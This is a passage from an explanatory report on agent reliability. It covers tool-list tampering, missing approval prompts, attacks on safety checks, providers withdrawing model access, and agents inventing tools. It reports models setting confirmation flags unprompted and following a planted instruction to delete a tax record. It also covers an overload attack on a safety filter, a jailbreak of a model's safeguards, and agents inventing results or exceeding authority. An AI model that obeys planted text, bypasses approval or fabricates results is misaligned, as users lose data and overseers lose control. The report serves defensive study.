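Rejecting a replacement also doesn't restore the tool the attacker deleted, so the redirection becomes a denial of service. This is usually less harmful but still leaves the task undone. The paper says that task completion under the defences was comparable to the baseline, but it uses "baseline" both for runs without an attack and for attacks without a defence, so it is unclear whether the agents finished their tasks.

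Binding is simpler for an MCP host, which has a separate client for each server and can record where every tool came from. But the server's operator can still change a tool. The host can store a fingerprint of each tool's definition (a short value computed from its text) and compare it with a new one whenever it fetches the list. This lets the host detect a new description or input, but not different code running behind the same definition.

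### Fixing the list and rechecking the plan

A host can also save the list when a task begins and ignore later changes. Since MCP no longer has sessions of its own, the host has to decide when a task starts and ends. A fixed list keeps new and altered entries away from the model, but it doesn't protect against changes an attacker made before the host saved it. In the WebMCP timing test, the attack worked only in that case.

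Freezing the tool list keeps the model from using tools that legitimate servers add during a task, such as after a login. If a server deletes a tool, the model still sees it in the saved list and can try to call it, but the tool no longer works.

A more flexible approach is to let the tool list change and recheck the plan when it does. Lee and colleagues propose that deleting, replacing or editing any tool should cancel the agent's plan or make the agent validate it again. Before each call, the agent would confirm that the tool's identifier, owner, inputs and annotations are the same as when it made the plan. If the cancel tool disappeared after the travel assistant had chosen a new flight, the assistant would reconsider before paying for a second ticket.

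This works only if the agent learns about the change in time, which it may not if its client uses a stored copy of the list. An attacker could also keep changing the list to force repeated rechecks, so the host needs a limit after which it stops and tells the user.

### Logging changes

Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should log tool use. Such a log shows which tools an agent called, but it may omit a tool that disappeared before the agent could call it. Lee and colleagues recommend logging every tool registration, deletion, replacement and edit as well as every call, and having the user approve high-risk actions such as payments. They did not test this log or the rechecking of plans.

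A log of changes would help an investigator tell whether the airline withdrew its cancel tool or a script deleted it. To be reliable, the log has to be stored outside the web page, where the script can't alter it.

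## Approval requests and safety checks that can be blocked

Asking users to approve payments and deletions protects them only if the requests reach them. Many applications that run agents don't pass these requests on, and many tools then act without approval. Automated safety checks can also fail by blocking work the user wants.

### How a tool asks the user

A host can show confirmation prompts. MCP also supports elicitation, in which a server asks the user a question through the host.

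Suppose the travel assistant calls an airline's cancel tool. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the airline's server can reply with a request for more input before it cancels anything. The host shows the request to the user, who can accept, decline or dismiss it, and the host's client repeats the call with the user's response attached. A dismissal is ambiguous, because the server receives the same response whether the user closed the window or a page failed to load.

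If the server needs a password or payment details, it has to send the user to a web page, which keeps the details away from the host and the model. In that case, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server has to check whether they finished.

The client must state with every request which kinds of question it can relay, and a server must not send any other kind. A host that relays none therefore removes the server's option to ask. The standard calls for servers to allow for this kind of failure, but it doesn't specify whether a server should then go ahead or refuse, as Yao, Yang and colleagues note in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026).

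Developers handle confirmation differently. One server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers, has confirmation rules but by default goes ahead with the action when it can't ask for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

Other servers only annotate their tools and leave the decision to the host. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), a host should assume that a tool without annotations can do damage, but hosts vary in how strictly they follow this rule. Hosts also can't rely on the annotations, since a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

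### How the study chose and labelled tools

Yao and colleagues measured what servers and hosts do in practice. They counted a tool as destructive if calling it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

MCP's official registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories (code projects). The researchers kept the 17,554 that were public, used Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, and were neither archived nor copies of other projects. From these, they selected the 200 with the most stars, a rough sign of popularity, and a random 800 of the rest. They read the code but did not run it.

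A search program found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because the name contained "delete" or "send". The researchers excluded 100 tools they had used to develop the program and drew 366 from the rest. They sampled separately from each kind of confirmation the program had detected, so that the sample would include rare kinds, and weighted the results to correct for this.

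Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, independently labelled each tool. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases and on what kind of confirmation it had in 95%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.70 and 0.93 respectively. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, settled the disagreements, and the final count was 269 destructive tools.

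To check the labels, two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same kind of confirmation for 58. They felt sure whether 56 were destructive, and the models' labels matched theirs for 51 of those. For the other five, the models' label was "destructive", but the people considered the action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this error would remove about 12% of the tools labelled destructive.

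The researchers also tested the models on tools whose correct labels they knew. They rewrote the confirmation code or annotations of 20 tools, left four unchanged and built 30 artificial servers. Both models labelled all 54 correctly.

The search program was less reliable than the labels. In 40 repositories whose tools the models listed in full, it had failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools. The researchers therefore added the missed tools to their estimates for all destructive tools:

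| Protection on the server's side | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Only an annotation that marks the tool as destructive | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| A question to the user, but the tool runs if the host can't relay it | 0.2% |
| A refusal unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

So an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain, and the share with no protection at all could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

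### When the host cannot relay the question

Very few servers use elicitation, so the researchers read the code of all 36 sampled repositories that mention it. Across 19 of them, 168 tools ask the user by default before doing something destructive.

If the host can't relay the question, 130 of the 168 tools can still run. Thirty proceed without an answer, and 100 fall back to a flag, an input such as "confirm = true" that the model can set without consulting anyone. The other 38 refuse. Some of the 19 repositories contain many such tools, but counting each repository once gives a similar result, since 13 have at least one tool that can run without an answer.

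A flag shows only that the model repeated its choice, though it may look like a confirmation in the server's log. Yao and colleagues asked agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a note from a test server that required a flag. In 135 of 160 runs, the model set the flag on its first call, before the server had asked for it and without asking the user. This did no harm because the user had requested the deletion, but the flag would have given no protection if the model had misunderstood the request.

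### What hosts do by default

The missing confirmations would matter less if hosts asked for approval themselves. The researchers examined 41 popular open-source hosts. Of these, 25 are applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does with an ordinary tool call under default settings. A second agent, made by a different company, traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

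Only seven of the 41 hosts show the user an approval prompt before ordinary calls, including the code editors Zed and VS Code. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, decides based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code lets a language model decide. The other 32 hosts have no approval step by default. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose and n8n.

SDK makers generally leave approval to developers. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer either an approval option or a way to run the developer's own code before each call, but the developer has to set it up. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as a hindrance and rely on sandboxing, while businesses want more detailed annotations.

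Of the 32 hosts with no approval step, 26 also don't show users elicitation requests by default. If a server connected to one of these hosts fails open, its destructive tools run without the user's confirmation. Yao and colleagues give the example of a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database requests confirmation only if the host supports it. Cline and LibreChat don't show that request with default settings, so the tool can delete the database without the user confirming.

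The researchers cite a broader study by Majeed and colleagues, which found that 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub have an approval step that can block a call. Majeed and colleagues checked whether the code contains such a step, while the researchers traced what happens by default.

### Tests with running agents

The researchers checked their reading of the code by connecting several hosts to a harmless test server with a tool for deleting notes. The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking when the server only annotated the tool as destructive. When the server required a flag, the model set it.

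The coding agents Codex CLI and Crush showed the user a dialog, and cancelling it stopped the call. When the researchers ran Codex CLI with no user present, it refused to delete anything because nobody could approve the deletion.

In another test, the user asked the model to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete a tax record as well. The researchers ran five inexpensive models on the four SDKs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to delete the record, while the other four models deleted it in 479 of 960 runs.

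All 180 attempts succeeded when the only protection was an annotation. When the protection was a flag that the planted text didn't mention, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded because the models set the flag themselves, so the flag stopped about a quarter of attempts. Results differed far more between models than between SDKs. More capable models may resist such instructions more often, but the SDKs provided no protection when a model followed them.

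### What each remedy costs

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of 41 hosts and checked whether default settings would allow a call without a person's approval. These settings would allow it in 74.9% of all pairs and in 60.7% of pairs where the host was an application.

These shares depend heavily on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the applications' share to 47.5%, almost exactly what it would be if none of the seven ever allowed a destructive call without approval. However, the researchers had to rely on documentation for these products.

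They then calculated what would happen if developers changed the defaults. The first two columns of numbers below cover pairs of the 25 applications with destructive tools. The last column covers pairs with tools that the search program flagged but the models classified as not destructive.

| Default | Runs without approval | Server refuses | User asked about a non-destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
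| Current settings | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitation everywhere would achieve little because so few servers have a question to relay.

Prompting would achieve much more. If every host prompted for each tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, only 5.4% of pairs would run without approval. These pairs involve destructive tools that their servers mark as safe. The true figure is probably higher because the search program missed many tools. Including those tools raises the figure to at least 10.6% for all hosts.

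The drawback of this default is interruption. Applications would request approval for non-destructive tools in 82.6% of pairs, about two and a half times as often as now. For all hosts, including SDKs, the share would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. The number of prompts a user would see depends on which tools the agent calls, which the study didn't measure. The study also counted a prompt as approval whether or not anyone would read it. A user who sees many needless prompts may start approving them automatically or choose "always allow".

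If every destructive tool refused to run when it couldn't request approval, no unapproved calls would go through, but 71% of pairs with applications would end in a refusal. Only seven of the 25 applications show elicitation requests by default, so on most of them the server could never get an answer. In 14.4% of pairs across all hosts, the tool would refuse even after the user had approved the call, because the host prompts the user but doesn't relay elicitation, so the server can't detect the approval.

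### False alarms and overloaded checks

Many systems also use an automated safety check, often a second language model, that can block a request or an action it classifies as dangerous. Such a check can be wrong. For example, text in a hotel review that the travel assistant reads may cause the check to reject an ordinary booking. If the text stays in the conversation, the check may reject every later payment too.

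An attacker can deliberately cause false alarms. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) identified this as a form of denial of service and showed that it could make safety filters reject most of a user's harmless requests. Making a filter stricter may therefore make this attack easier, even as it hinders attackers trying to get harmful requests through.

A check can also take too long. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that material an agent reads can overload a safety check based on a language model, in one case making the system up to 148 times slower. When several agents share a check, overloading it can stall all of them.

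A time limit keeps the system from waiting forever for approval. If the limit passes without an answer, the system must either allow the action or block it, as it must when a fraud check cannot run. Allowing actions by default (failing open) lets harmful ones through unexamined, while blocking them by default (failing closed) stops legitimate work.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel protested against driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise cars. A cone forced a car to stop, according to Curry's *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them* (2023). The car then stayed where it was until someone removed the cone, according to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), which also mentions dozens of such incidents.

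The group opposed the expansion of robotaxi services, which state regulators were about to vote on. It protested openly. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that one organiser told reporters the image of a costly car "being disabled by a common traffic cone" was meant to be funny.

Mission Local reported that the cars treated a cone as a sign of an emergency. If so, the protesters used cones to set off false alarms, but neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about why the method worked. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who studied driverless cars using open-source data, told Mission Local that cautious programming can make a car stop even when it could safely continue. His findings weren't specific to either company.

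Whatever the exact cause, the protesters removed the car's option to drive even though they had no access to its software. They also became controllers in the sense used here, although they owned neither the car nor the road.

### Robotaxis waiting for confirmation

On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped because of a power outage in San Francisco that involved no adversary. A fire at a substation had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city.

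Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo repeated this explanation to state regulators in January.

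The cars could still send requests, but these were of little use if no answer came in time. A backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can handle them. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 workers each answer one request a minute and cars send 100 a minute. The queue grows by 30 every minute, so after ten minutes it contains 300 requests and a new one waits more than four minutes.

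A city hearing in March 2026 revealed that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that the cars stopped 1,593 times in the affected area during the outage. Waymo said just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The total doesn't separate stops to wait for confirmation from stops for other reasons.

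Stopping also endangered other people. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters' access at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The city also had to wait for help from Waymo. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency workers, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

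Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked during smaller outages. It has since reduced its reliance on them. Its product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now send information to the whole fleet in a regional outage, so that a car at a dark signal doesn't need to request confirmation. This removes the bottleneck but also a human check, so safety at those junctions depends more on the car's own decisions.

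### Choosing between failing open and failing closed

The better default depends on how often the check would have stopped something and what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a person would have rejected the action, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, and C the cost of refusing an action that the person wanted. On average, failing open costs pL and failing closed costs (1 − p)C. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

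p > C / (C + L)

Suppose deleting the wrong file would cost a user €1,000, while refusing a deletion they wanted would cost €5 of their time. Failing closed then costs less on average if the chance that the user would reject the deletion is above 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. If they would reject one deletion in 100, failing closed costs an average of about €5 per request and failing open costs €10. If they would reject one in 1,000, failing closed still costs about €5, but failing open costs €1.

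This calculation uses the same p whether or not the check is working, which is reasonable for a random fault. But an attacker who plants an instruction to delete a file and then disables the check raises p almost to 1 for that request. If the system fails closed, the attacker would instead disable the check when a refusal would do the most harm, such as just before a payment deadline.

The harm from failing closed also depends on what the system does when an action is blocked. If a server doesn't delete a note, everything stays as it was, but a car that stops partway through a junction may already be blocking it. Pulling over would be safer for the car than stopping in place, provided it can still do so without waiting for approval.

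A developer can choose what each tool does by default when approval is unavailable. The travel assistant could keep searching for flights but refuse to pay or cancel. For destructive tools, Yao and colleagues suggest that a server that can't request approval could return a preview of the action instead of performing it. The user can then see what is waiting for approval, and the agent has less reason to look for an unsafe workaround.

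They also propose that MCP let a host declare that it obtains human approval for tool calls. A server could then accept the host's approval prompt as sufficient and refuse only when nobody had asked the user. This would avoid refusals after the user has agreed, but the server would have to trust the declaration. Elicitation already requires much the same trust, since the host relays the user's answer and could invent it.

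## Providers, platforms and governments that withdraw access

The travel assistant needs a model, an airline's booking interface and access to websites. Different companies own these, and each can lawfully withdraw access by ending a contract, changing its terms or closing an old product. A government can also order a company to cut off access. In recent cases, notice has ranged from six months to none.

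### OpenAI and Cursor

The code editor Cursor offers models from several providers under contract. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed ending Cursor's access to OpenAI's models on 12 November. That gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. It would keep providing existing models to Cursor until the cut-off but would not supply new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

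OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. SpaceX now owns Twitter and Musk's AI company, xAI. After Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI. Musk also admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training one model on another's output, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

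Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic said it would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API key, a code that identifies the customer for direct billing, or by going through the cloud services Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. However, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that several of Cursor's features depend on model access that Cursor itself provides, so a personal key would not have restored them.

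In the end, OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the editor now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra.

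The agreement includes stronger protections on how customers can use OpenAI's models and their output, but the companies did not disclose its financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams without describing it. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public.

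Cursor's existing OpenAI models therefore kept working, but Cursor apparently lost about three months of access to new ones under its own contract.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf, another AI coding tool, had much less time to prepare. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted its access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said at the time that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Users could still connect to Claude with their own API keys.

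AI Central attributes the restriction on Windsurf to Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing AI systems. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a more commercial reason, saying it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf lost access because OpenAI planned to buy it, but OpenAI never completed the purchase. OpenAI, by contrast, waited until SpaceX owned Cursor before withdrawing access.

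Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude after discovering that OpenAI employees had used it for internal benchmarking before a major release.

Providers have a legitimate interest in stopping customers from copying their models. But a provider that sells its own coding tool also benefits when a rival tool loses a popular model, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more. In either case, developers can no longer use that model in the rival tool.

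### Websites that turn agents away

Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon argued that shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision whether to admit them. It also cited risks to customers' data.

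Perplexity replied that an assistant acting for a user should have the same access as the user. It accused Amazon of wanting people to keep seeing its advertisements.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet's assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the court decides the case. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

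The judge's distinction matters for any agent that logs in for its user. Even if a user gives an agent their password, the site's owner may still be able to refuse the agent. If Amazon's position prevails, customers will still be able to shop by hand but not through their agents.

In October 2025, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to exclude companies whose main product there was a general-purpose chatbot. The change took effect for existing services on 15 January 2026, and OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew ChatGPT and Copilot from WhatsApp. The new terms still allowed other businesses, such as airlines, to use chatbots to answer customers' questions.

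Meta said general-purpose chatbots strained a system it had designed for businesses to message their customers. Competition authorities were concerned that Meta's own assistant remained on WhatsApp while its rivals had to leave. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms that excluded rivals while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. In March 2026, Meta said it would let rival chatbots back on WhatsApp in Europe for a fee.

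The Italian order shows that a regulator can restore an option as well as remove one. It applied only in Italy, so a chatbot blocked for a user in Rome could still be available to one in Paris.

### Retired models and interfaces

Companies also withdraw products because they are old or expensive to run. Microsoft closed its Bing Search APIs, which many agents used to search the web, on 11 August 2025, about three months after announcing the decision. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) Microsoft directed developers to a search feature in its own agent service. That feature lets a model use search results in an answer but doesn't give the developer the raw results, so developers whose programs ranked or stored them needed another supplier.

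AI companies retire models in the same way. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a program that still requests one of these models will get an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working the same day.

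OpenAI recommends a replacement for each model, but switching can require more than changing the model name. GPT-5 has a "minimal" setting for how much it reasons before answering, which GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna don't support. A natural substitute is "none", but GPT-6.2 Sol, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 itself, doesn't accept it.

Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December 2026, it planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models automatically, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Programs keep working, but their answers, speed and cost change.

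An error is more disruptive than an automatic switch but easier to notice. An error stops the travel assistant until its developer chooses a replacement model, whereas after an automatic switch the assistant may keep booking flights with a model the developer has never tested. The old name then refers to a different model, as happens when someone reuses the name of a deleted package, although Google announced the change and named the replacements.

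### The US government's order on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

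CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. In Kujur's terms, the government wanted a mask that removed the models only when the user was a foreign national, but Anthropic removed them in all situations.

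Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. Such checks would let them withdraw access from fewer users next time, but users would have to prove their nationality to use a model.

Anthropic's other models kept working. In its own products, sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, while new ones used the customer's default model or Claude Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Requests to Fable 5 from developers' programs failed.

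The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

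The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But the government gave no details of its security concern in its letter, so its case is hard to assess. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

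The model returned with a new automated safety check, called a classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, so users have slightly less access to the restored model for ordinary work than they had before it was withdrawn.

### Backups that fail together

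A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. A developer can avoid one by arranging a second route to the same model, but whether the second route helps depends on who withdraws the first.

OpenAI's planned cutoff of Cursor covered one customer's contract, so a developer with a personal key or an Azure account could still have reached the same models. The directive on Fable 5 applied to the model itself. Anthropic therefore also had to stop offering it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which left even customers with accounts at all three without access.

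LLM Gateway, which passes developers' requests to different AI providers, lost both its routes to Fable 5, one through Anthropic and one through Amazon Bedrock. Its automatic routing skipped the model, and direct requests returned an error. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* attributes the loss to "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic". The cause was probably the directive, in which case customers who relied on the notice would have been wrong about who controlled access to the model.

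Opus 4.8 was a working backup because the directive named only two models. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have removed it too, and a model from another American company could be subject to orders from the same government. This risk is inferred, since no order that broad has been issued. But after the shutdown affected customers in Britain, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee.

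A developer can instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The original provider can't switch off a copy on the developer's own computer, but governments can still restrict its use. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor told two congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. The committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts.

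### Leverage over the dependent party

If a customer can't easily replace a service, the threat of losing it may be enough to change the customer's behaviour, so the controller can benefit without withdrawing access.

The clearest documented example is Fable 5. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that the government lifted its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including detecting and addressing security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell it about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Not all of these commitments resulted from the shutdown, since some continued work that began before the directive.

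SpaceX accepted stronger protections after OpenAI threatened to leave Cursor. The threat may have caused this, but neither company has said so. OpenAI's small share of Cursor's traffic would have weakened the threat, although that share may understate how much some customers valued its models. SpaceX also had leverage, because OpenAI would have lost a popular outlet for its models by leaving.

People outside these relationships can also trigger a withdrawal. Amazon's researchers did not control Fable 5, but their report led the government to act. There is no evidence that they wanted the model shut down, and Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

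A hostile party could try to do the same deliberately, by finding a minor bypass in a competitor's model and presenting it to officials as a serious one. This is not known to have happened. It would resemble the false alarms that make a safety filter reject harmless requests, but would affect a whole model. Minor bypasses would probably not be hard to find, since Anthropic expects researchers to keep discovering them.

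An agreed way to measure severity would make this tactic harder. Anthropic is drafting a framework for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass in Amazon's report would score low on added capability. The framework would not bind a government, though, and the companies drafting it have an interest in keeping their own models available.

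### Replacing a component in a hurry

When access ends suddenly, a developer may have to replace a model before testing the alternative. In June 2026, customers who opened a new session in Anthropic's products could be switched to Opus 4.8 with no time to test it on their work. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which allows much more preparation, but the recommended replacement can change in the meantime. In mid-November, TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol or Terra as the replacement for the GPT-5 family. By early December, it listed GPT-6.2 Sol for GPT-5, so a developer who had started testing 6.1 Sol might have had to begin again.

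These changes are documented, but the claim that they make agents less secure is an inference. The accounts of the Fable 5 shutdown describe failed requests and interrupted work, not break-ins. However, models can respond very differently to an attack, as Yao and colleagues found with planted instructions. Only one model never followed the instructions, and a developer who had tested an agent only on that model would have learned little about the agent's safety on the others.

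The replacement can also be safer than the original, especially if the old model is several years out of date. The danger comes from giving an untested model the same permissions as the one it replaces. A developer could let the travel assistant's backup model search for flights immediately, but block it from paying or cancelling until it has passed the same tests as the original.

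## What agents do when an option is missing

Suppose the airline withdraws its cancel tool while the travel assistant is exchanging the Lisbon ticket. The assistant can respond in four ways. It can tell the user what it couldn't do and leave that part undone. It can find a permitted alternative, such as the cancellation form on the airline's website. It can make up a tool to call or a result to report, such as a cancellation number. Or it can exceed its authority, for example by logging in with an airline employee's password.

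If an agent reports that an option is missing, the user loses some time, and if it uses a permitted alternative, the user may lose nothing. Inventing a result is worse because the user may act on false information, and crossing a boundary can harm people who have nothing to do with the task.

### Invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models that had no suitable tool. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, uses 296 tools and a set of requests, each of which only one particular tool could answer. In one test, the model had no tools, but the user asked it to use one by name. In the other, it had a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A language model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

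| Model | Version | Invention with no tools | Invention or misuse with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
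| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

In every pair, the version that reasoned before answering did worse. To find out why, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool-using tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Before training, the model invented tools 34.8% of the time when it had none. This rose to 41.4% when it learned to call tools directly, and to 90.2% when it had to write out its reasoning before each call.

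The data and the reward were the same in both cases, so the reasoning step seems to matter. But the model that reasoned also learned the tasks much better, so some of the difference may come from how much training had changed it. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also led to more invented tools.

Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest replies lowered it to 55.8% but made the model worse at using the tools it had.

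These are small models, and the newer Qwen3 models rarely invented a tool when they had none. In the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt for reasoning models also included instructions to think and then call functions, which probably encouraged calls. In a real application, the "unknown tool" error may let the agent correct itself, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

### Invented results

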